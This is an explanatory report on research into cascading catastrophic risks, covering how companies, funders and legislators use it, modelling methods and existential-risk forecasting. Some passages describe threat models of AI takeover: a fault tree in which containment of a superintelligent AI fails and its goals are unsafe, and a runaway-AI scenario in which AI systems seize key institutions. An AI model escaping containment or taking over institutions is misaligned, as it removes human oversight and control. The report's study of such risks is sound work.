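# How research on cascading catastrophic risks is used to develop, fund and regulate technology

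## What cascading-risk research is and who decides with it

Cascading-risk research studies how one harmful event triggers or worsens others, so that the total damage exceeds what each would have caused alone. It covers events ranging from power cuts and bank failures to the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Many researchers in the field want companies, funders and governments to use their results when deciding which technologies to build, pay for, require or forbid.

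One well-documented cascade began on 14 April 2010, when the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent a plume of ash over Europe. *Ash and aviation in Europe* (Reichardt, 2018) explains that international aviation guidelines advised aircraft to avoid ash-contaminated air completely. Authorities closed much of the continent's airspace. About 5,000 flights operated on 18 April, compared with 25,000 a week earlier, according to *The Economic Impacts of Air Travel Restrictions Due to Volcanic Ash* (Oxford Economics, 2010), a report for the aircraft maker Airbus.

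The effects soon spread beyond aviation. Nissan stopped two plants in Japan because it could not get sensors that were normally flown in from a factory in Ireland, and BMW stopped three in Germany, according to the trade magazine Automotive Manufacturing Solutions. Kenya's exporters of flowers, fruit and vegetables put their losses at US$3 million a day. Airlines could not carry bone marrow for transplants. *What are cascading disasters?* (Alexander and Pescaroli, 2019) lists this among the many consequences that went largely unobserved while attention was on the meteorology and air traffic control.

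Oxford Economics estimated that the first week of the 2010 Eyjafjallajökull eruption cost the world US$4.7 billion in lost output. Mani and colleagues (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, point out that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo was 100 times greater in scale but cost about US$740 million in 2021 money. The comparison is rough, since the two totals may not count the same things, but it supports their main point that the damage depended less on the size of the eruption than on what lay downwind.

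*Preparing for High-impact, Low-probability Events* (Lee, Preston and Green, 2012) found that governments and industry bodies had planned for an ash cloud lasting about three days. The same volcano had erupted for 13 months in the 1820s. The report judged that a global economy built on just-in-time delivery could tolerate about a week of disruption, and many of the businesses surveyed for it said that a few more days would have taken them at least a month to recover from.

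### Four terms that overlap

The word "cascading" describes how damage spreads. Alexander and Pescaroli think the usual image of a line of toppling dominoes is too simple. They argue that a secondary event can do more harm than the trigger where weaknesses of different kinds overlap. The earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011, for example, killed about 100 people, while the tsunami it caused killed at least 19,360. The radiation released from the Fukushima nuclear plant may take half a century to clean up.

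Risks cascade because of dependence, the degree to which one event changes the probability or the damage of another. Writers differ on how broadly to define cascading risks. Alexander and Pescaroli classify an earthquake that happens to strike during a cold spell as "compound risk", because neither event caused the other. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a Stanford paper that models economic decline up to 2075, uses "cascading risks" for any "risks that amplify each other", which would include the earthquake in the cold spell. The wider definition is more useful to decision-makers, because a rescue service faces more deaths in the cold whether or not one event caused the other.

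Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails because its parts depend on one another. Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, define it as the potential for individual failures "to cascade into a system-wide failure". A cascade, then, is the usual route to a systemic failure, though most cascades stop short of one. European air travel did fail as a system for several days in 2010, while the car plants were expecting to restart without significant losses. (The European Union's AI law gives "systemic risk" a legal meaning of its own.)

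"Global catastrophic" and "existential" describe how bad an outcome is, regardless of its cause. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms or sets back civilisation worldwide, but there is no agreed threshold for that harm. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office, lists competing thresholds: 10 million deaths or US$10 trillion in losses; the deaths of 10% of the world's population (about 800 million people today); or the deaths of 25% (about 2 billion) together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

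The choice of threshold determines which events count. Covid-19 caused about 7 million recorded deaths and perhaps 20 million in all. By deaths alone, it passes the lowest threshold only on the higher estimate and falls far short of the other two. The 1918 influenza may have killed 100 million people, or 5.4% of humanity, which is still below the 10% threshold. The Black Death's status is unclear. Sundaram and Mani cite estimates that it killed more than half of the world's people, but Kemp and colleagues chose 25% to set apart catastrophes without historical precedent, and they place the Black Death in a lesser category. A law or grant programme that covers "global catastrophic risks" without giving a number leaves open which of these events would qualify.

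Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or, in wider definitions, of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Applying the wider definitions requires judging which prospects matter, which cannot be done by counting deaths. Most researchers treat existential risks as the extreme end of global catastrophic risks, although some use the two terms as synonyms, as *The existential risk space of climate change* notes. A nuclear war whose smoke blocked sunlight and destroyed harvests could fall under all four terms. The ash cloud was a cascade and, for aviation, a systemic failure, but it fell far short of a global catastrophe by any of the thresholds.

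### Where the research comes from

Four lines of work feed the field, and they do not rest on the same kind of evidence.

Disaster researchers contributed the idea that disasters depend on vulnerability as well as hazards. Until the early 1980s, the standard model treated damage as the direct result of a hazard such as a flood or earthquake. Alexander and Pescaroli credit the geographer Kenneth Hewitt and his colleagues with overturning this model in 1983. In the view that replaced it, the hazard is a trigger, and the root cause of a disaster is the vulnerability of whatever the hazard strikes. Research on how hazards set off other hazards had begun in the 1960s and 1970s (a single earthquake can cause as many as 20,000 landslides). Research on how vulnerabilities interact came later and is harder, because a vulnerability can be fully seen only after something has gone wrong.

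The study of industrial accidents added the idea of tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, such as a nuclear power station, a fault spreads from one component to the next before operators can understand or stop it. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in such systems, however careful the staff. Finance also has a long record of contagion, in which one bank's failure weakens the banks that lent to it. During the Great Depression, amid widespread bank failures and bankruptcies, output in the United States fell by nearly 30%.

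Existential-risk researchers were slow to study cascades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and much of the early work studied hazards such as asteroids, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence separately. In the history that Sundaram and Mani retell, only the third and latest wave of scholars treats catastrophe as a property of networked systems. The literature is still small. In *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues counted about 10 documents in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, some of which mention the subject only in passing. They recommend closer links with research on systemic risk and on policy.

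Most of what researchers know about how chains of failure spread comes from past disasters, accidents and banking crises, which were far smaller than the events that existential-risk researchers worry about. Human extinction has never happened, so researchers have to rely more on argument than on data to judge whether lessons from these smaller events apply to it.

### Who uses it, and what they receive

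The Stanford paper names three groups with a stake in such work: private innovators, public funders and legislators. Private philanthropies belong with the funders.

A company has to decide whether to build or release something, and with what safeguards. Carmakers in 2010 had to decide how many sensors to keep in a warehouse. Holding spare stock costs money even when aircraft are flying normally, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that business and government still struggle with how to balance the cost of resilience against the worst case, and with who should pay. The decision is harder for a firm releasing a new technology, because much of the damage from a cascade would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Financial firms also read this research. The Global Risk Institute in Financial Services published Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global systemic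 stresses*, on the drivers of "polycrisis", the entanglement of several global crises at once.

Funders want to know where additional money will do the most good. They therefore have to compare unlike things, such as a vaccine programme and a volcano observatory, so they want numbers more than any other group does.

Legislators must decide what to require and of whom. British hospitals, for instance, must have generators and 11 days' supply of diesel. Alexander and Pescaroli report that few of those generators are adequately tested and many are poorly maintained, so the requirement doesn't ensure that they will work. Cascades make it especially hard to decide who should be regulated. After the ash cloud, a lawmaker could have imposed requirements on airlines, engine makers, air traffic authorities or the factories that kept no stock. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022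 made the government itself responsible for assessment.

Researchers can give these users five main things. The simplest is a scenario, which describes how events might unfold, with or without an estimate of how likely they are. Alexander and Pescaroli call for one that covers months without air travel.

A causal map goes further and shows which event leads to which. In *Appraising cascading systemic risks, 'watchpoints', and interventions*, Oliver, Doherty and colleagues (2025) brought 36 experts together for workshops on air quality, biosecurity and food security in the United Kingdom. The workshops produced maps of 39 cascades and 681 interventions and "watchpoints" (data sources that would show a cascade starting). One co-author was from the government's environment department.

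In the same project, participants scored each cascade for likelihood and impact, and the team selected the four highest-scoring cascades in each subject for closer study. Oliver and colleagues hold that systemic risks are too complex for a proper probabilistic assessment. The scores therefore rank the cascades by concern, but a funder cannot use them to work out whether the top cascade is twice or a hundred times as likely as the tenth.

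Some researchers estimate probabilities, but these are of little use unless the event is defined. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by volcanoes at 1 in 10,000. Other scholars objected that the volcanic risk could be as high as 1 in 6, and Sundaram and Mani present Ord's figure as a wild underestimate that could deprive volcano research of funding. But both volcanic figures could be correct, because Ord's is for a permanent catastrophe and his critics' is for an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation.

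Finally, an estimated loss expresses the damage in money. The estimate of US$4.7 billion for the ash cloud relies on modelling, even though the event was over and flight records were available. Oxford Economics counted 7 million affected passengers, while Alexander and Pescaroli give 8.5 million stranded.

### Direct, conceptual and symbolic use

Officials can receive a risk estimate without changing any decision because of it. Scholars of public policy have studied this gap since the 1970s. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) described seven senses in which officials "use" research. Later writers, including the US National Research Council in *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), commonly reduce them to three.

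Direct use, which the literature calls instrumental, means that research changes a decision. For example, a carmaker might read that supply chains can tolerate a week without air freight and therefore store ten days' worth of sensors. Conceptual use means that research changes how people understand a problem. It would be conceptual use if the carmaker's managers began to ask which of their parts travel by air at all. In symbolic or tactical use, people cite research for a decision they have already made, as the managers would if they had already ordered a warehouse and quoted the research to win over the board.

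Boswell (2014) divides symbolic use into substantiating use, which lends authority to a particular policy, and legitimising use, which makes an organisation look competent and deserving of its budget. An organisation may sincerely want good research to legitimise itself and never act on the findings.

The William T. Grant Foundation's *Conceptual Use of Research Evidence May Be More Common Than You Think* describes a study of how the US Congress used research in its work on childhood obesity between 2000 and 2014. The researchers found 6,684 instances of research use in bills, hearings and floor debates, and classed 68% as conceptual, 13% as instrumental and 12% as tactical. The conceptual and tactical shares depend heavily on the decision to count attempts to change other people's understanding as conceptual. Attempts to persuade other policymakers made up 73% of the conceptual instances.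 If every one of those speakers had already made up their mind, the conceptual share would fall to about 18% and the tactical share would rise to about 62%, while the instrumental (direct use) share would stay at 13%. The true conceptual and tactical shares are presumably somewhere between these figures and the reported ones.

The one close study to hand suggests a similar pattern among funders. For *How are mathematical models … used, or not, by global health organisations?*, Christen and Conteh (2021) interviewed seven modellers and six staff of the organisations that commission their estimates of deaths averted by vaccines. They could not trace any specific decision to a specific piece of research. One employee said that managers did not base trade-offs directly on the estimates, though the figures did shape a general sense of what was worth funding. The organisations mostly used the estimates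 to show accountability and raise money. Christen and Conteh call the overall pattern conceptual, but much of it fits Boswell's legitimising use at least as well. Thirteen interviews cannot show that direct use never happens, but vaccine modellers can work from actual outbreaks and death counts, so it would be surprising if estimates of unprecedented catastrophes influenced budgets more.

*New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* (Amara, Ouimet and Landry, 2004) surveyed 833 government officials and found that all three kinds of use played a significant role at the same time. Symbolic use is the hardest to establish because, as the review *Looking both ways* observes, policymakers may not admit to it or even be aware of it.

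A citation in a law, a grant announcement or a company's safety policy is weak evidence by itself, because it is consistent with direct, conceptual and symbolic use. The order of events is better evidence. A claim of direct use needs an identifiable piece of research and a later decision that differs from what the decision-maker was already planning. Conceptual use is harder to detect, and its signs include a new category in a risk register or a question that nobody had asked a supplier before. If the decision was public before anyone commissioned the study, symbolic use is the most likely explanation.

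## Building a model of a cascade

A risk model describes the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimates their likelihood and severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, split the work into scenario building, which describes the chain of events, and risk estimation, which quantifies it. They argue that both are needed, because estimates alone give an incomplete account of the risk, and a decision-maker who has only scenarios cannot weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it.

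To model a cascade, researchers have to choose the hazards, map the causal links between them, set the degree of dependence between them and estimate the damage. The degree of dependence often determines the result, and it usually has the least supporting evidence.

### Choosing hazards and mapping the links

A model can only contain cascades among the hazards it includes. Researchers usually identify these hazards from earlier literature and expert surveys. According to the newsletter article *What could go wrong?*, Stauffer and colleagues used both methods in a 2023 report for the UN's disaster-reduction office. They were looking for hazards "with escalation potential", meaning those that could set off a global catastrophe when combined with certain vulnerabilities.

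Specialised risk assessments consider fewer hazards. A volcanic assessment, for example, may cover ash fall but neglect the mudflows and toxic gases from the same eruption. *Multi-Hazard Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Damage Prediction* (2025) gives this example and warns that studying hazards one at a time may significantly underestimate the total risk.

Engineers use two standard diagrams to show the links in a cascade. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. An event tree starts from an initiating event and works forwards, branching at each safeguard according to whether it holds or fails. Analysts often combine the two, using an event tree to set out the sequence and fault trees to estimate the chance that each safeguard fails. A "bow-tie" diagram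 puts causes on the left of a critical event and consequences on the right.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a disaster caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. An AND gate joins six conditions, so the disaster happens only if all of them hold: such an AI is possible, someone builds its first version, containment fails, human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals. Barrett and Baum left out probabilities because many of the values were highly uncertain. The tree is still useful in practice because blocking any one of the six conditions would prevent this particular disaster.

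However, the tree barely constrains the probability, because the diagram is the same whether the six conditions are independent or linked. Suppose each condition had an even chance. If they were independent, the probability of all six would be 1.6%. If one underlying fact determined whether all six held or all six failed, it would be 50%.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that each step in a cascade needs its own argument, because support for one step does not establish the whole pathway. For instance, evidence that an AI system could cause a serious accident does not show that the accident would spread or that society could not recover from it.

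Some chains do not fit in a tree because they contain feedback loops. In a bank run, for example, withdrawals weaken the bank, which prompts more withdrawals, so a tree would have to repeat the same branch for each round. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls such pathways non-linear and recommends traditional risk techniques only for linear ones.

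### Setting the dependence

Suppose a hillside has a 5% chance of a wildfire in the next ten years (hazard A). A landslide (hazard B) has a 2% chance over the same period if there is no fire and a 20% chance if there is one, because the burned roots no longer hold the soil. These numbers are invented, but fires do make landslides more likely, and *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems* (2018) uses landslides after fire and deforestation as an example of this pattern.

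The probability of both events is 5% × 20%, or 1%. The landslide's overall probability is (5% × 20%) + (95% × 2%), or 2.9%. An analyst who knew only the two overall probabilities and assumed the events were independent would multiply 5% by 2.9% and get 0.145%, about a seventh of the correct figure.

| Outcome over ten years | Actual probability | Assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and landslide | 1.0% | 0.145% |
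| Fire only | 4.0% | 4.855% |
| Landslide only | 1.9% | 2.755% |
| Neither | 93.1% | 92.245% |

The mistake is easy to miss because both columns give the correct overall chances of a fire and of a landslide. If separate agencies kept the fire and landslide records, each could check its own figure and find nothing wrong.

This mistake is easier to make with a fault tree than with an event tree. At an AND gate in a fault tree, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the events below it, which gives the right answer only if the landslide's probability is entered as 20%, its chance after a fire. An analyst could easily enter the overall 2.9% instead, because a landslide survey would supply that figure. In an event tree, the probability on each branch is already defined as conditional on everything that came before it.

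A Bayesian network represents each event as a node, with arrows from each event to the events it directly affects. Each node has a table of the event's probability for every combination of its causes. In the hillside example, the landslide's table has two rows, 2% without a fire and 20% with one. The network can also be used to estimate the probability of a cause from its effect. If a landslide has happened, the chance that there was also a fire is the chance of both (1%) divided by the total chance of a landslide (2.9%), or about 34%. *A Data-Driven Probabilistic Framework for Cascading Urban Risk Analysis Using Bayesian Networks* (2025) applies the method to cities and traces a chain from air pollution through water quality to public health.

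The tables grow quickly as causes are added. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. For rare catastrophes, nobody has data for most of those rows. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain a loop, so it still can't directly represent the one in the bank run. Touzet and colleagues point out that the arrows themselves are a strong assumption that can be hard to validate.

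They also discuss copulas, mathematical functions that combine the separate probabilities of several hazards with a description of how the hazards vary together. A copula could reproduce the 1% joint probability in the hillside example without assuming that fires cause landslides. That might be enough for an insurer setting a premium, but a forest service deciding whether to spend money on fire prevention would also need to know whether fires cause landslides. If they do, preventing every fire cuts the landslide risk from 2.9% to 2%. If logging causes both instead, by leaving dry debris that burns and removing the roots that held the soil, the joint probability could still be 1%, but preventing fires would leave the landslide risk at 2.9%.

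The order of events can also matter. A fire makes a later landslide more likely, while a landslide that strips the slope bare may leave little for a later fire to burn. *Multi-stage models* shows that when three components have to fail and the order affects the later probabilities, the analyst has to evaluate six possible sequences separately. With five hazards, there are 120 possible sequences.

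Repeated attempts at the same thing can also depend on one another. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends deceptive emails to break into a company. The attacker learns from failed attempts, so a model that treats each attempt as independent will understate the risk of an eventual break-in.

Where hazards recur often enough, researchers can estimate the dependence between them from records. The review *Fragility Modeling of Power Grid Infrastructure for Addressing Climate Change Risks* (2025) reports that Reed, Friedland and colleagues fitted models to the damage Hurricane Isaac did to Louisiana's power grid, and that the models that included interactions among wind, rain and flooding fitted best. No such records exist for a nuclear war during a pandemic, so the modeller has to supply the equivalent of the 20%, and the joint probability changes in proportion to that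 figure. For the hillside, 10% would give a joint probability of 0.5%, and 40% would give 2%.

### Estimating the damage

If the damages from two hazards add up, dependence between the hazards doesn't change the expected loss. Suppose the fire and the landslide would each cost €10 million. The expected loss is 5% of €10 million plus 2.9% of €10 million, or €0.79 million, whether or not the two are independent.

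That changes if the two disasters cost more together than they would separately. Suppose a fire would close the only road and keep rescuers from reaching the victims of a landslide, raising the combined cost from €20 million to €50 million. The expected loss is then €1.09 million, but the analyst who assumed independence would get €0.83 million. If the town could survive a loss of €20 million but not one of €50 million, the chance of ruin matters more than the average loss, and the analyst's estimate of that chance is still too low by a factor of seven.

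Often nobody knows how much damage two disasters would do together. *A Public-Private Insurance Model for Natural Risk Management* (2020), a study of earthquake and flood cover for Italian homes, could not determine whether a house struck by both would suffer more or less than the sum of the two separate losses. It used the sum because joint events are rare and because the sum errs on the safe side if the true damage is smaller. This is sensible for a house, since an earthquake and a flood cannot both destroy it, but less safe for a country, where the first disaster may use up the money and staff needed for the second.

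### Simulating a whole system

In a system simulation, the modeller sets rules for how each part behaves, and a computer calculates how trouble spreads. The simulation can include feedback loops. Because the dependence between parts results from the rules, the rules need testing.

*Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure* (Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger, 2025) builds a model of a cascade from records of world trade. Each country has a capacity, roughly its annual output. A country that loses a fraction ξ of its capacity passes a loss of ν × T(ξ; α) to each trading partner, where ν is the value of the trade between them and T is a function with one adjustable parameter, α. The trade between the two countries then shrinks by the fraction ξ. The partner passes its loss on to its other partners and can also pass some back to the first country, but only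 once.

The researchers chose the parameter α to match countries' losses in the Great Recession of 2007–2009. With that value, the model explained about two-thirds of the variation in losses between countries (R² = 0.66). They then compared the model with estimates for the 2011 floods in Thailand, the invasion of Ukraine and two hypothetical Korean crises. The model's ranges fitted these estimates reasonably well, but the test was a loose one because estimates of the Thai floods' global cost ran from about 0.5% to 1.1% of world output and the Korean figures came from another model.

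The simulation assumes that a global cascade is already under way, so it cannot show whether a shock would start one. Gajewski and colleagues acknowledge that, because every country in the model suffers losses and none can gain from another's trouble, the simulation would fail for the Russian financial crisis of 2014, which did not spread worldwide.

Their main example is a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. They take an earlier estimate of 57 million immediate deaths, count each death as the loss of one year of average income, and add the lost industrial output. The median global loss is US$812 billion, or about 0.8% of world output. The World Bank attributed a similar loss, 0.7%, to the invasion of Ukraine. The estimate covers economic losses spread through trade but leaves out nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, so a funder who saw only the dollar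 figure would badly misjudge the war's severity.

The same simulation is better suited to comparing responses. If other countries could redirect all their trade with India and Pakistan, only India and Pakistan would have losses in the model. A government that trusted the rule for how losses spread could simulate cases where only some trade can be redirected, to estimate how much trade diversification would be worth.

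Other simulations rely on judgement. The model of 11 global systems in Homer-Dixon's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5* (2025) combines a very large number of qualitative judgements about how each system affects the others. It generates more than 4 million possible states of the world in 2040, of which only three are highly stable. More than 3 million of the others drift towards one of the three, which he calls "Illiberal Decline", a future of poverty, authoritarianism and violence. The other two stable states are a general collapse and a small "Hope" state with strong democracy and rising wellbeing.

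Homer-Dixon treats the stable states as the probable ones, but the figure of 3 million counts combinations, and there is no reason to assume they are equally likely. The world also starts from one particular state. Different judgements could move the boundaries between the three futures. The model can help people look for routes from the present to the better outcome, but it does not give the probability of reaching it.

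### The Stanford 2075 model

In the Stanford paper *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad (2024) asked how many catastrophes would have to coincide to put humanity on a path towards extinction. Open Philanthropy supported the work with a grant. The paper's intended readers in companies, funding bodies and legislatures could easily remember and repeat a single number, so it matters where that number comes from.

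The researchers began with five scenarios for the years to 2075: a long boom that ends in collapse, a climate cataclysm, runaway AI, the escape of synthetic organisms, and a third world war. To quantify them, they selected 19 indicators of technology, governance, the economy, society, health and the environment. They had wanted 64, but dropped candidates including health security, corruption and planetary boundaries because data were lacking or measures overlapped. They projected each remaining indicator to 2075 using 10 to 50 years of past data, then adjusted the projections to fit the scenarios.

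The model represents every kind of harm as a change in growth rates. A "high" impact means a 50% change in the annual growth rate, a "medium" one means 30%, and in most cases a negative shock slows growth without reversing it. An economy growing at 3% a year would therefore grow at 1.5% after a high negative shock, and would still expand by about 45% over 25 years.

This choice produces odd results. In the story about synthetic organisms, the Earth succumbs to contamination, but in the model GDP keeps rising at or above its normal rate because the industry's growth offsets the losses. Undheim and Ahmad say they disregarded the long-term ecological effects here. GDP also climbs steeply in the runaway AI scenario, while AI systems and allied elites take over key institutions. In the climate story, only 20% of the 2025 population is left by 2075, yet GDP in the model recovers by then. GDP therefore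 cannot serve as a proxy for existential risk, because it can improve while most people die or lose control of their institutions.

Undheim and Ahmad based the recoveries in their model on the Great Depression, assuming that a catastrophe's effects last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years. Their result that the world would recover from even a deeply catastrophic single event within 25 years largely reflects this assumption. In the world war scenario, nuclear winter cuts GDP in 2070 by 80% of its 2025 level, and by 2075 GDP has barely returned to that level. If the cut leaves output at a fifth of the 2025 level, the economy must grow by about 38% a year for five years, during what the paper describes as a collapse of government across the industrialised world.

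To model cascades, the modellers combined the stories in three ways and added a "monster" scenario in which everything goes wrong. In these scenarios they made growth rates negative and allowed only a minimal rebound before 2075. In the monster scenario they also multiplied the damage by 1.1 to 1.3, without explaining how they derived that range. The combined scenarios show little or no recovery, which the modellers had assumed from the start. They acknowledge that they did not try to trace specific chains in which one disaster causes another. Gajewski and colleagues' simulation is much narrower, but it includes a rule for how losses spread that could have failed its tests.

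The number of catastrophes needed to cause severe impacts also depends on the assumption about how they interact. When Undheim and Ahmad assumed that two events did twice the damage of one, they found no severe impacts until five to seven events had accumulated. When they let events amplify each other, fewer were needed, but the paper gives two different figures: three to five events with a "modest interaction effect" in the abstract, and "two or more" in the conclusion.

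The number of catastrophes it takes for civilisation to fail depends heavily on how their damage combines. Suppose one catastrophe does 10 units of damage and civilisation fails at 60. If damages add up, it takes six catastrophes. If each new one doubles the total, the damage runs 10, 20, 40, 80, and it takes four. If each new one triples the total, it takes three. Multiplying the added-up damage once by 1.3 only reduces the number from six to five. Undheim and Ahmad had no past case of several global catastrophes from which to estimate how damage combines.

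None of these numbers measures how many disasters it would take to cause extinction. The paper's scenarios stop at steep economic decline, and Undheim and Ahmad write that even the monster scenario did not immediately lead to extinction. They also describe their work as a set of if-then conditions, with no probabilities assigned to the "if" parts. They conclude that one of their hypotheses, that extinction-level events are exceedingly rare, might still hold, but a model without probabilities could not have tested it.

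Undheim and Ahmad defend the model as a conservative first attempt. Few researchers had put numbers on scenarios like these, and the model includes no "doomsday" factor. They argue that real damage would be far worse, because economic losses would interact with deaths, conflict and ecological harm that the model leaves out. They would like future studies to use 10, 100 or 1,000 times as many indicators.

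The defence is fair for the omitted harms, but the model is not conservative throughout. Blocking the rebound makes the combined scenarios look more disastrous, while assuming a Depression-style recovery makes the single events look less so. According to the paper, governments had already softened the Depression with their own measures. Adding thousands more indicators would not help much while the interaction between catastrophes remained an assumption.

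The model can still inform some decisions through conceptual use. A government could use the combined scenarios to choose what to rehearse, or to check whether several of its recovery plans rely on the same reserves. A company could ask whether a crisis that stopped its main supplier would also stop its backup. A research funder might conclude that the interaction between catastrophes deserves study because the model's results depend heavily on it.

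Undheim and Ahmad's model does not show a funder how to divide money between pandemics and AI, or a legislator whether to license a laboratory technique. Those decisions require knowing how likely each event is and how much a measure would reduce that likelihood. Undheim and Ahmad nevertheless conclude that humanity must avoid significant cascading effects "at all costs", and that society should reject innovations if it identifies early that they harm others. They concede that the trade-off with innovation can be significant, but their model provides no way to calculate it.

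The Stanford group has not published a revised model that would settle these questions. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's page for *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* lists the original study and symposia in 2025 and 2026, but no successor to the study. The group's other related work uses different methods. For *Cascading Polycrisis Showdown 2040*, it invited 25 people to a seven-hour role-play in which a pandemic, a world war, runaway AI, climate collapse and a stock market crash strike within days of each other. The event's announcement gives no results.

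The model's time frame fits poorly with the findings of an earlier companion survey. *Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023) reports that the 145 experts surveyed did not consider 2075 a relevant date for human extinction, although they were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond.

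## Judging probabilities for catastrophes that have never happened

Undheim and Ahmad assigned no probabilities to their catastrophes, and Barrett and Baum included none in their fault tree for AI. A funder who wants to compare an AI disaster with a nuclear war has to find those probabilities elsewhere. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe three ways to produce them: extrapolate from past events, deduce them from a model, or rely on someone's judgement.

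### Extrapolation, deduction and judgement

Motor insurers extrapolate from past accidents among similar drivers (a "reference class"), assuming that next year will be much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that using a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

When an event has never happened, the historical record rules out few estimates of its probability. No two nuclear powers have exchanged nuclear strikes since the Soviet Union became the second such power in 1949. Even if the chance had been 3.8% every year, the world would have had a 5% chance of getting through the 77 years since then without an exchange. By the usual statistical standard, the record is compatible with any annual chance from zero to 3.8%. Over the next century, that range gives a probability of an exchange between zero and 98%.

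Deduction works well for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often large ones occur, even though nobody has seen one. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin global agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an exception, because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process. For AI, some forecasters have assumed that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain, and have then made further assumptions about how much that is. Even if these assumptions were right, they would not show whether people could keep control of the system.

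Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting people's probability judgements when data are lacking. Most of the probabilities cited for AI risks in policy debates come from it or from individuals' own guesses.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor call it the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, though they distrust its results. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters took part in four stages of deliberation. Some were experts on particular risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Nobody could collect a reward in 2100 for predicting extinction correctly, so the institute tested bonuses for persuasive explanations and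 for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

The overall medians in the table below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the AI medians from Narayanan and Kapoor, and the nuclear war medians from a reader's comment under the announcement. A "catastrophe" here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

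| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Individual estimates varied much more than the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

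Estimates differ on which risks are largest as well as on how large they are. The superforecasters thought extinction by nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction by an engineered pathogen. Toby Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, which makes the pandemics about 33 times as likely. Ord was estimating a broader kind of catastrophe than extinction, but that hardly explains such a large reversal. A funder choosing between a biosecurity programme and a nuclear one would favour different programmes depending on which estimates it used.

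Few participants changed their minds about existential risk after four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) would find this puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation and there was little prospect of anyone proving them wrong. They note in support that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. But the same pattern would appear if those people sincerely expected the danger to come late.

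Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This may reflect general pessimism. It may also reflect a belief in cascades, since someone who expects AI to help people make pathogens or to destabilise nuclear deterrence should give higher estimates for all three.

The figures also depend on who took part and how the institute asked for estimates. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which is unusually concerned with existential risk. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's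 participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the estimates by a factor of 1,000.

### Why the sceptics and the worried stayed apart

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic initially put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, while the median worried participant put it at 25%.

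Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate ended at 0.12% and the worried participants' at 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The definition included only cases in which AI caused human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or world output below US$1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It excluded cases in which an AI system seized power but left billions of people alive and productive.

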